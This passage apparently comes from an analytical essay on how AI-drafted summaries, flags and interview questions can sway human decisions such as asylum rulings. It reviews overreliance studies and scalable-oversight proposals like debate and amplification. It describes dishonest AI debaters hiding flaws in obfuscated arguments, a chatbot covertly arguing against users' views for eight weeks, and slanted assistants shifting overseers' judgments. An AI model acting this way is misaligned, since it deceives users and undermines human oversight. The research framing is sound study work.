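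An interviewer's expectations can have a similar effect by shaping the questions she asks. In 2003, Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky paired 52 volunteer interrogators with 52 suspects, some of whom had committed a mock theft. They led some interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty and others to expect that most were innocent. Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, particularly when the suspect was innocent. Other volunteers who listened to recordings of the interviews judged the suspects questioned by these interrogators to be more defensive and somewhat more likely to be guilty.

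The last result matters most for the asylum case. Suppose the AI's flag leads the official to expect a lie, and the AI's first question presumes one. The woman becomes defensive, and the transcript accurately records this. A second official who reads the whole transcript without AI help would still be reading evidence that the AI helped to create.

A missing question can matter even more than a badly worded one. At one point in the threshold model, the official is 47% confident and about to refuse. Suppose that 80% of truthful claimants and 30% of untruthful ones would give a convincing answer to an open question about how the woman kept track of time. A convincing answer would raise the official's confidence to 70%. With the question on her list, she would grant about 54 of 100 such claims instead of none, and decide 75 correctly instead of 53. These percentages are invented, but one good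 question can plausibly outweigh several small tilts, and if it is never asked, rereading cannot supply the answer.

### Questions that an AI drafts

Experiments in which a human interviewer works from AI-drafted questions seem to be very rare, for both hearings and asylum interviews. One of the closest is a 2024 study by Samantha Chan and colleagues, in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. People interviewed by a chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who filled in a survey. But the researchers chose the misleading questions, so the study is better evidence of how a chatbot can reinforce a false suggestion than of what questions an AI would draft for an official.

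An AI's questions might well be better than the official's own. Human interviewers have expectations too, and some don't probe enough. A model can write an open, neutral question about every part of the account in seconds. An agency can also test the model in ways that would be impractical with a person, for instance by running the same file a hundred times with small changes and checking which topics disappear from the list or which questions become worded as if the person is lying.

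Such a test would reveal bias in the questions but not its effect on decisions. To measure this effect, researchers could recruit volunteers whose true stories they know, randomly assign interviewers different AI-drafted question lists, and compare how often interviewers using each list reach the right conclusion. This would cost more than an experiment with summaries, because each list requires a new interview, and a volunteer who is interviewed again will remember her earlier answers.

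### Does it help to judge first?

Warning people about anchors does little. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, the effect persists even when researchers tell people which way the anchor will pull them. Requarth reports the same for the biased autocomplete experiments, where people's attitudes shifted despite a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards. He also cites a study in which people who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance on law school admission questions but judged it less accurately.

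A more promising approach is to record one's own view before opening the AI's output, as Pesapane advises radiologists to do. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

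*Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested the remedy on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a view first seems to make people stick to it, which reduces the AI's influence without necessarily improving the decision. An official who had already written "not credible" might dismiss a helpful flag.

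Writing questions first should have less of this drawback, because the official can use both her own list and the AI's. Suppose she and the AI would each think of the crucial question 60% of the time. If she starts from the AI's list and adds nothing, she asks the question 60% of the time. If she writes her own list first and then combines the two, she asks it 84% of the time, provided their oversights are independent. They won't be if she has already read the same AI's summary and flags, so she would have to write her questions straight after reading the transcript. This reasoning still needs testing, since the experiments on judging first were about answers, not questions.

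The added time is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues found, to their surprise, that recording a provisional reading did not make radiologists slower overall. But the radiologists would have had to look at the X-ray anyway, whereas an official may be using the AI to avoid drafting questions from scratch. If writing her own questions took 15 minutes per claim, 1,000 claims would require 250 extra hours, or about seven weeks of one official's work. An agency that could not spare that time could have officials write their own questions for a random tenth of claims and count how often their lists contained an important question that the AI had left out.

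## Splitting tasks so that people can oversee AI

Researchers who propose task decomposition hope that, by checking work in small pieces, people can stay in charge of work that is too hard to judge as a whole. AI often helps with that checking, whereas an official who writes her own questions before opening the AI's list keeps her judgment separate from the AI's.

### How the proposals work

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. The researcher Beth Barnes explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). First, a model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger problem, passes parts of it to copies of the model and combines their answers. A second model learns to imitate that whole team, so it can do the team's work alone. The person then uses copies of the second model to solve a still larger problem,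 and the cycle repeats.

The final model in effect imitates a large tree of people who pass questions down and answers up. Suppose the official splits "Is this account true?" into five questions, one of which is whether the two release dates can be reconciled. Each person who gets a question splits it into five more, and so on. Three levels down there are 125 small questions, such as which month the woman named at the interview. No one above the bottom level handles more than one question and five answers, yet the top answer draws on all 125. The underlying hypothesis, called factored cognition, is that people can do complicated thinking as a collection of small, mostly separate tasks, with each worker seeing only a little of the context.

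Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to evaluation. AI developers often train a system with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's ratings which outputs they prefer. When the outputs become too hard to rate, people get help from AI assistants trained earlier on easier tasks. For example, an official might rate an AI's drafts of entire asylum decisions while one assistant checks the quotations and another summarizes the country reports. The work is divided as in the earlier asylum example, but here the official's ratings train the next system, so if the assistants bias her ratings, that system learns the bias.

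A third proposal is debate, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

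The judge therefore checks only one path through the tree. This matters because an argument that is short in the AI's own terms can become impossibly long when every step has to make sense to a person, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested task splitting on entire novels. They trained GPT-3 to summarize small sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. Because each attempt covered only part of the task, these people could work quickly without having read the books.

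The summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human ones. Another model that used only these summaries scored competitively on a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, so the summaries evidently kept much of the plot. That was impressive for GPT-3, though a current model can read the whole novel at once.

The method also lets errors pass easily from lower-level summaries to higher ones. A person who checks a higher-level summary against the summaries below it can't see what those summaries left out. If each level keeps a given detail 80% of the time, the detail survives three levels only about 51% of the time, although no single level looks especially unreliable.

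Splitting can also make a detail look unimportant. The woman's remark that she lost count of the days in a windowless cell matters because she gave two release dates, but those dates are elsewhere in her file. A model that summarizes only the ten pages around the remark has no reason to keep it, and a careful person given the same pages would probably drop it too. A better model wouldn't fix this, but a second pass might. Once someone notices the two dates, they can send a new question down the tree asking whether the woman said anything about keeping track of time, though this only works if the person at the top thinks to ask.

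### Can people judge every piece?

The argument for splitting tasks depends on three premises: people can judge each piece correctly, correct pieces combine into a correct whole, and whoever chose the pieces chose well.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can judge every piece. They examine the plan to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe, and they worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Splitting up a safety assessment doesn't remove such tasks. One piece might be to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about whether the new model covertly pursues its own goals. Experts are likely to disagree about that, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling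 all assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

The asylum file has the same problem. Anyone can check whether the two dates differ, but deciding how much the difference should count against the woman is nearly as hard as the original question, and splitting that decision further doesn't help much. Even if a system answered a hundred easy questions about the file, the outcome could still depend on this hard one.

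Even tasks that look mechanical contain judgment calls. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated tests for bad behavior in AI models, where an agent must decide which behaviors to look for, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. Flagging inconsistencies between two documents similarly requires deciding which differences count.

Bowkis and colleagues say splitting a task still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true in safety research. In asylum work, it is probably true of finding and comparing passages, but much less so of deciding what they mean.

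They also point out that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If an agency retrains its summarizer on officials' corrections, the retraining will tend to remove only the slants that officials notice.

### Do correct pieces make a correct whole?

Even if people can judge each piece, the whole can still be wrong, and they may be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. They report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

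In their simplest illustration, a quick test proves that a very large number has prime factors but doesn't reveal what they are. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims into narrower ranges, almost all of the resulting claims are true.

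Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they could build less obvious examples for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that it is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, a wrong answer rests on many plausible claims, some of which are false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

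Spot checks are little help. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. She can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out had about 30 steps each and were less than half finished. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right.

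Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to break it. They thought many important decisions can't be justified either way, and that this problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

An official who weighs evidence is in a somewhat better position than a judge who checks a long proof, because one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin her conclusion. But Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that closely fits the asylum file. A debater can make several claims that are each correct but misleading together. Under the earlier rules, the opponent had to dispute one claim, and none of them was false. The remedy was to also ask in every round which answer is better given these claims, so that the opponent could attack the overall impression.

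An agency could copy this by having someone review whether the summary, flags and questions together give a fair picture of the file, which would be better than checking each output alone. However, the reviewer would have to know what was missing, and the claimant's lawyer, the person most likely to know, may never see the summary.

Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI is safe but all rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is accurate. This is another example of correlation neglect, which they say existing oversight methods can't handle satisfactorily.

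### Estimating instead of refuting

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to get around obfuscated arguments by changing the second debater's job. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, instead of having to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the subclaim. The prover gains points in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the human judgment if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

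For example, suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover has no good reason to call any of these estimates too high or too low, so it can't expect to gain anything. Under the older rules, the opponent would have had to guess which subclaim was false and would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

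The price is that some correct arguments lose as well. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then an argument with stability $\rho$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{the overall answer changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

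however the errors are correlated. Smaller values of $\rho$ are better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. To remove the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, and this gives $\rho = 4$. By contrast, a chain of 30 steps in which any error is fatal has $\rho = 30$, because a 1-in-30 chance of error at each step could mean that exactly one step is always wrong.

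The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can do well against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim. It also proves that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that holds it off on average, even if the subclaims are hopelessly obscure, with computing effort not too much greater than the prover's. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from how an earlier draft defined stability.)

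"Not too much greater" holds only if each claim is split into very few subclaims. The paper's bound on the estimator's effort grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim, because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false answers. This lets it account for correlations among the subclaims in one split, but it is far from a general solution to the problem of overlapping evidence. Irving, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Bowkis and colleagues, still considered that problem open in 2026.

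For an asylum official, instability is the more serious limit. The woman's claim starts at 62% in the threshold model, and three small shifts can flip the decision, so an argument for granting it would probably fail the stability test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting such arguments as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense if the argument is that a new AI system is safe to use. It makes less sense for asylum, where rejecting the argument for a grant means refusing someone who may be telling the truth. The method could help identify cases that depend on small shifts, but someone would still have to decide them.

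### Who chooses the pieces?

In the original form of amplification, a person splits the question into smaller ones. Developers often leave this to the AI instead, because it is quick and people find the work tedious. The AI then influences which questions anyone considers, as it does when it drafts questions for an interview.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was particularly unsure about. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its own confidence. It passed the subtasks on which it was least confident, about a fifth of them, to crowdworkers, then combined all the answers into a final one.

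The results depended heavily on the type of question. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people on questions about long texts and 10 points higher on factual questions that required a search, but about 42 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from no more than about 30 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

Accuracy did not change on three sets of questions about deception, in which participants had to judge, for example, whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini had written subtasks about the conversation's surface content. If the conversation was about gardening, the subtasks were about gardening advice and none were about whether the AI was being deceptive, so people could have answered them all correctly without getting any closer to the answer.

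The third premise clearly fails here, apparently by accident. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might split the questions better. But a reviewer who only checked the answers to the subtasks would not have noticed. The equivalent in the woman's case would be a list of well-worded questions about the demonstration, the arrest and the release, with none about the conditions in her cell.

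*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a larger study of 416 people and 3,957 questions. This time the AI, a Gemini model, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. Gemini suggested editable answers to the subtasks it was confident about and left the others to people. It then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

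Without Gemini, the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of questions. With Gemini's subtasks, it was right on 64.5%. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. So people corrected Gemini on about eight of every 100 questions, instead of 13.

In another condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and with reasons. In cases Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Sonnet's favorite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people rarely picked the right one, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred. Offering alternatives does little to make people's judgments independent of the AI if one answer is more convincing than the others.

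This is some of the most direct evidence that AI help with subtasks can shift people's judgments towards the AI's, but it has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the change. Gemini also suggested a final answer, which an assistant limited to subtasks would not do. People often had little left to decide. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

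In the same study, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people's errors and either model's. An agency that buys its summarizer and its flagging tool from different companies may therefore get less independence than it expects. An official who reads the file without AI help would probably add more independence than a second supplier's model would.

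### Showing evidence or showing conclusions

If people tend to copy an AI's conclusions, an obvious remedy is to show them only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences from an AI's answers were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show or hide each part of this output.

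On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right about 60% of the time. Ten groups of about 72 people each judged such sentences with different kinds of help. People with no help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and selected quotes 73.3%. None of the other kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

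The reason is that the effect of the AI's help depended on whether its verdict on a sentence, shown or hidden, was correct. When it was correct, evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised it to about 85%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the evidence did about as well as people with no help (64.0% against 61.5%), but people who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people with no help. In these cases, showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, but showing it with a confidence score did. These harms occurred even though the screens warned people that claims might be missing and that the evidence could mislead them.

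A system that accepted the AI's confident verdicts and sent the rest to people with evidence was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI alone. So a human check can improve results even when the AI is more accurate overall.

In a later round, the pool of crowdworkers had become more practiced, and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An experienced caseworker is presumably more like these workers than like the beginners, so hiding the AI's conclusions from her might matter more than giving her evidence.

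Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 162 people, who checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. The researchers made 30% of the details wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%). But the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. The rates of accuracy and acceptance together imply roughly the following:

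| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% |

An agency that looked only at overall accuracy and speed might well choose the explanations, and its staff would then miss more than half of the errors. People who saw explanations also trusted the original AI more, although they did not trust the explanations any more than other groups trusted the paragraphs or the article. Irons and colleagues connect this to older research on stages of automation, which found that help with gathering information was safer than help with deciding.

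The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. Participants thought that a second AI was checking the answers. The study is therefore a poor guide to honest explanations but a fairly good test of a biased assistant. On answers that drew together several parts of an article, participants with the full text were more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about using excerpts to judge whether someone's account is credible, since that judgment also depends heavily on drawing things together.

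*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from explanations. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and certainty score, and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. People could accept each verdict or choose to do more research. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates.

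Easy access to the sources may explain why. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who got explanations had no article to check them against, while participants in the study by Warren and colleagues had two documents one click away. But everyone in the Warren study had this access, so that study can't show how much it helped. Access wasn't enough in the DeepMind study, where people who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning also saw its quotes and still relied on it too much.

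People were also less likely to open all the documents when they had an explanation (about 56%, compared with 83% without one). This did no obvious harm with only two documents per claim, but an official with a 50-page transcript could skip much more.

For the asylum file, these results favor a tool that shows the two passages about the woman's release side by side, with page numbers, over one that labels them a "contradiction" and explains why the label fits. They also favor keeping the full transcript easy to consult instead of replacing it with excerpts.

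### When the evidence is slanted

In the experiments that favored showing evidence, nobody deliberately gave people one-sided evidence. Jain and colleagues grouped their sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, and acknowledge that the search results and quotes may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. That would explain why showing evidence did no harm when the verdict was wrong. The study therefore shows that people can do without an AI's conclusions, but not that they can detect bias in the quotes it selects. In the model of the prosecutor and the judge, the prosecutor could sway the judge using only honest evidence.

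The errors in these tests were also mostly independent. If a crowdworker wrongly trusts the AI about one sentence, she isn't any more likely to find support for that mistake in the next. Someone who catches one planted error in an article has a reason to be more suspicious of the other answers. But when the pieces share a bias, they support each other. In the woman's file, for example, the summary, the flag and the questions all return to the same two dates, so checking each quotation only makes the case against her look better documented.

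## Experiments that test several kinds of help together

If a summary, a flag and a drafted question all point to the same two dates, together they might shift the official's judgment no more than the summary alone would, or three times as much. Researchers can't tell which if they vary only one kind of help at a time. They need to give some people one kind of help, some another and some both, which few studies of AI assistance have done.

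### Predictions and annotations in intensive care

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested an AI early-warning tool on 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The study compared four conditions: no AI, a prediction (the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention), annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs, and both together.

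The three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well unaided participants told emergencies from other patients. Suppose unaided nurses' average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 100% loss would eliminate this three-point gap, and a 120% loss would leave the nurses 0.6 points more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies. Unaided nurses easily handled some of the cases the AI got wrong.

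Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so highlighting data without stating a conclusion moved people's judgments. But adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. If the two effects added up, the judgments of participants who saw both should have moved further than those of participants who saw only the prediction. Perhaps participants treated the annotations and the prediction as one opinion from one source, which would be some evidence against correlation neglect.

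There are other explanations. A percentage may give a nurse all the information the annotations could, and a ten-point scale leaves little room for a second aid to move a rating further in the same direction. A prediction also comes close to stating the conclusion. The asylum tools give the official no such number to dominate her judgment, so the effects of a summary and a flag might add up more.

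Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong. Morey and colleagues don't attribute this to laziness or to deliberately deferring to the AI. They recommend testing people and AI together and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, because a good average can hide rare but severe failures.

### Summaries and highlighting for law students

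In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two AI subtasks, summarizing and highlighting, separately and together. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Students randomly received a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both or neither. They answered factual questions and rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win on the merits. The same model produced the summaries and the highlighting, which was darker on words that had more influence on the summary.

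Neither kind of help detectably changed the merits ratings, alone or in combination. Factual accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. Students with only highlighting finished in just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% faster than the 22 minutes students took without AI. Summaries alone saved no time. Students who got both were slower than those with only highlighting, though this difference could be due to chance.

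In a parallel study with the same participants, the highlighting did not change how the law students divided their time among the sections of a complaint. They always had the full document on screen, and they were equally likely to scroll to the end with or without AI. Radiologists, by contrast, looked at less of the breast when they had AI marks.

So two AI subtasks from the same model can leave a judgment nearly unchanged. But Nielsen and colleagues tested only good help. They chose complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, 58 of the 100 in the original pool. A fair summary shouldn't change anyone's view of the merits much. To test whether the assistant had decisive influence, they would have needed two equally accurate summaries that leaned in opposite directions.

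The experiment was also too small to rule out modest shifts. With about 103 students on each side of a comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations, depending on how similar each student's three ratings were. Each shift in the threshold model was only 0.13 standard deviations. The experiment could have missed even the effect of the one-sided search summaries, which moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

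### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence that small influences don't build up comes from politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

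Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect carried over directly to the caseload in the threshold model, it would flip between 1% and 2% of decisions, compared with about 5% for each of the illustrative shifts. Three subtasks in one afternoon seem much less threatening when eight weeks of covert argument had so small an effect.

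Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that AIs can win debates with people but can't make them listen.

The asylum official, however, has to use the summary in every claim as part of her job, while the chatbot could argue only when its user raised the topic. The participants already had views on the policy and could hear about it from friends or the news. The official has never met the claimant, and almost everything she knows about the claimant comes from the file and the interview. If the AI controls what she sees of these, it can influence her decision without arguing for an outcome.

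The larger figure does not carry over to a summarizer either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The paper attributes the advantage to how quickly the AI supplied large amounts of information. Coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. A summarizer gives the official less information than the file does, so any influence it has must come mostly from selection and wording.

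The covert experiment also tested a different kind of accumulation from the one in the threshold model. It measured repeated pushes on one opinion, with weeks for each push to fade. In the threshold model, all the pushes act on one claim, and the total effect grows because each new claim gets its own pushes. The official's general attitude to asylum seekers does not have to change. Even a shift of one percentage point would change the outcome of at least 100 claims in 10,000.

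The result is evidence against a different fear, that months of slanted summaries would gradually make the official's own standards stricter. An agency could check this by having officials decide a batch of practice claims without AI before they start using the tools, then a similar batch, again without AI, several months later.

### A test with eight arms

A direct test of the asylum example would vary all three subtasks at once. Researchers would write mock claims and prepare two summaries, two sets of flags and two lists of questions for each claim. One version of each would lean towards granting the claim and the other towards refusing it, and experts would check that both were equally accurate. The versions can be combined in $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ ways, or arms, and each official would get one combination at random for each claim. To avoid repeating interviews, the researchers could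 write the claimant's answers to all the questions in advance and show officials only the answers to the questions they asked.

No published study appears to have run this test. The law-student experiment comes closest, but it had only two subtasks and no biased versions of either.

The results would include main effects and interactions. The main effect of the summary is the average change in the grant rate, across all versions of the other subtasks, when researchers replace a summary that leans towards refusal with one that leans towards a grant. An interaction means that the effect of one subtask depends on the version of another. The table gives invented grant rates for different versions of the summary and flags, with the questions held fixed, under three possible patterns.

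| Summary leans towards | Flags lean towards | Effects add up | Either tool protects her | Either tool sinks her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Grant | Refusal | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Refusal | Grant | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Refusal | Refusal | 40% | 40% | 40% |

"Either tool protects her" could happen if a mention in the summary or a flag is enough for officials to learn about the windowless cell. The grant rate would then fall only when both tools leave the cell out, so an auditor who swaps one tool while the other still points to the cell will find no effect.

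Either tool alone could turn a decision against someone if one reason for doubt is enough and a second adds nothing. The nursing results look more like this, since annotations changed judgments when used alone but made no significant difference when added to predictions.

The summary has a main effect of 5 percentage points in both of these patterns, so main effects can't distinguish them. The interaction can. Write $g$ for the grant rate, with one subscript for the way the summary leans and another for the flags ($G$ for grant, $R$ for refusal):

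$$I = (g_{GG} - g_{RG}) - (g_{GR} - g_{RR}).$$

This is the summary's effect when the flags favor the claimant, minus its effect when they don't. It is zero if the two tools' effects simply add together, −10 points if one favorable tool is enough to protect her, and +10 points if one unfavorable tool is enough to defeat her claim.

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found an interaction of this general kind. They randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to receive information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, both, or neither. The AI generally advised people to cut their spending. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it barely changed how uncertain they were or how well they understood economic concepts. A drafted question could similarly change what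 an official does about two conflicting dates, even if it doesn't change how sure she is about why they conflict.

An experiment could also find no interaction on average even if many of its claims flipped only because of the combination of subtasks. In the threshold model, the woman's claim fails only in the arm in which all three subtasks lean against her. But other claimants in the model's caseload start closer to the threshold or further from it, and averaging across them all leaves almost no interaction. Each subtask has a main effect of about 10 points, and the three add up to about 31.

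### How many decisions the test would need

The smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect between two arms depends on the number of decisions in each. If each arm has $n$ decisions and the grant rate is near $p$, it is approximately

$$\delta = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting a real difference of that size), and each $z$ is the corresponding point on the normal distribution. At 5% significance and 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a shift of 5 percentage points near a grant rate of 50%, researchers need

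$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

cases per arm, or 12,560 in all eight. At half an hour per claim, that is almost four years of one official's working time.

Main effects take fewer decisions to detect than interactions of the same size, because each main effect compares half of all the decisions with the other half. Detecting a 5-point main effect requires 3,140 decisions in total, fewer than 400 per arm. An interaction compares four groups, each with a quarter of the decisions, and its estimate is half as precise. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore requires four times as many decisions, the full 12,560. The 10-point interactions in the table would require 3,140.

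These figures assume that every decision is independent. If each official stays in one arm, differences in how strict the officials are add noise to the comparison, and the researchers need more decisions. Giving each official claims from all eight arms mostly solves this problem, but she may then notice that the assistant leans in different directions on different claims.

An agency could start with two arms, one in which all three subtasks lean towards a grant and one in which they all lean towards refusal. If each subtask contributes 5 points, the gap is 15 points and the test needs only about 175 decisions per arm. The test would show whether the combined influence was large enough to justify the full experiment, but not which subtask was responsible.

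Grant rates alone don't show whether officials have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. In an experiment described in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text, either without AI or with one of four combinations of AI recommendations, explanations and tools for exploring the evidence. The researchers measured sensitivity (how well people distinguished texts with the theme from texts without it) separately from decision criterion (how readily people said the theme was present). The eight-arm test could do the same by using mock claims whose truth is set in advance. A slanted assistant might change only the criterion, replacing wrongful grants with a similar number of wrongful refusals. Overall accuracy would then stay about the same, as it did for the judge whose 30 wrongful acquittals became 30 wrongful convictions.

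### Measuring the AI's total share

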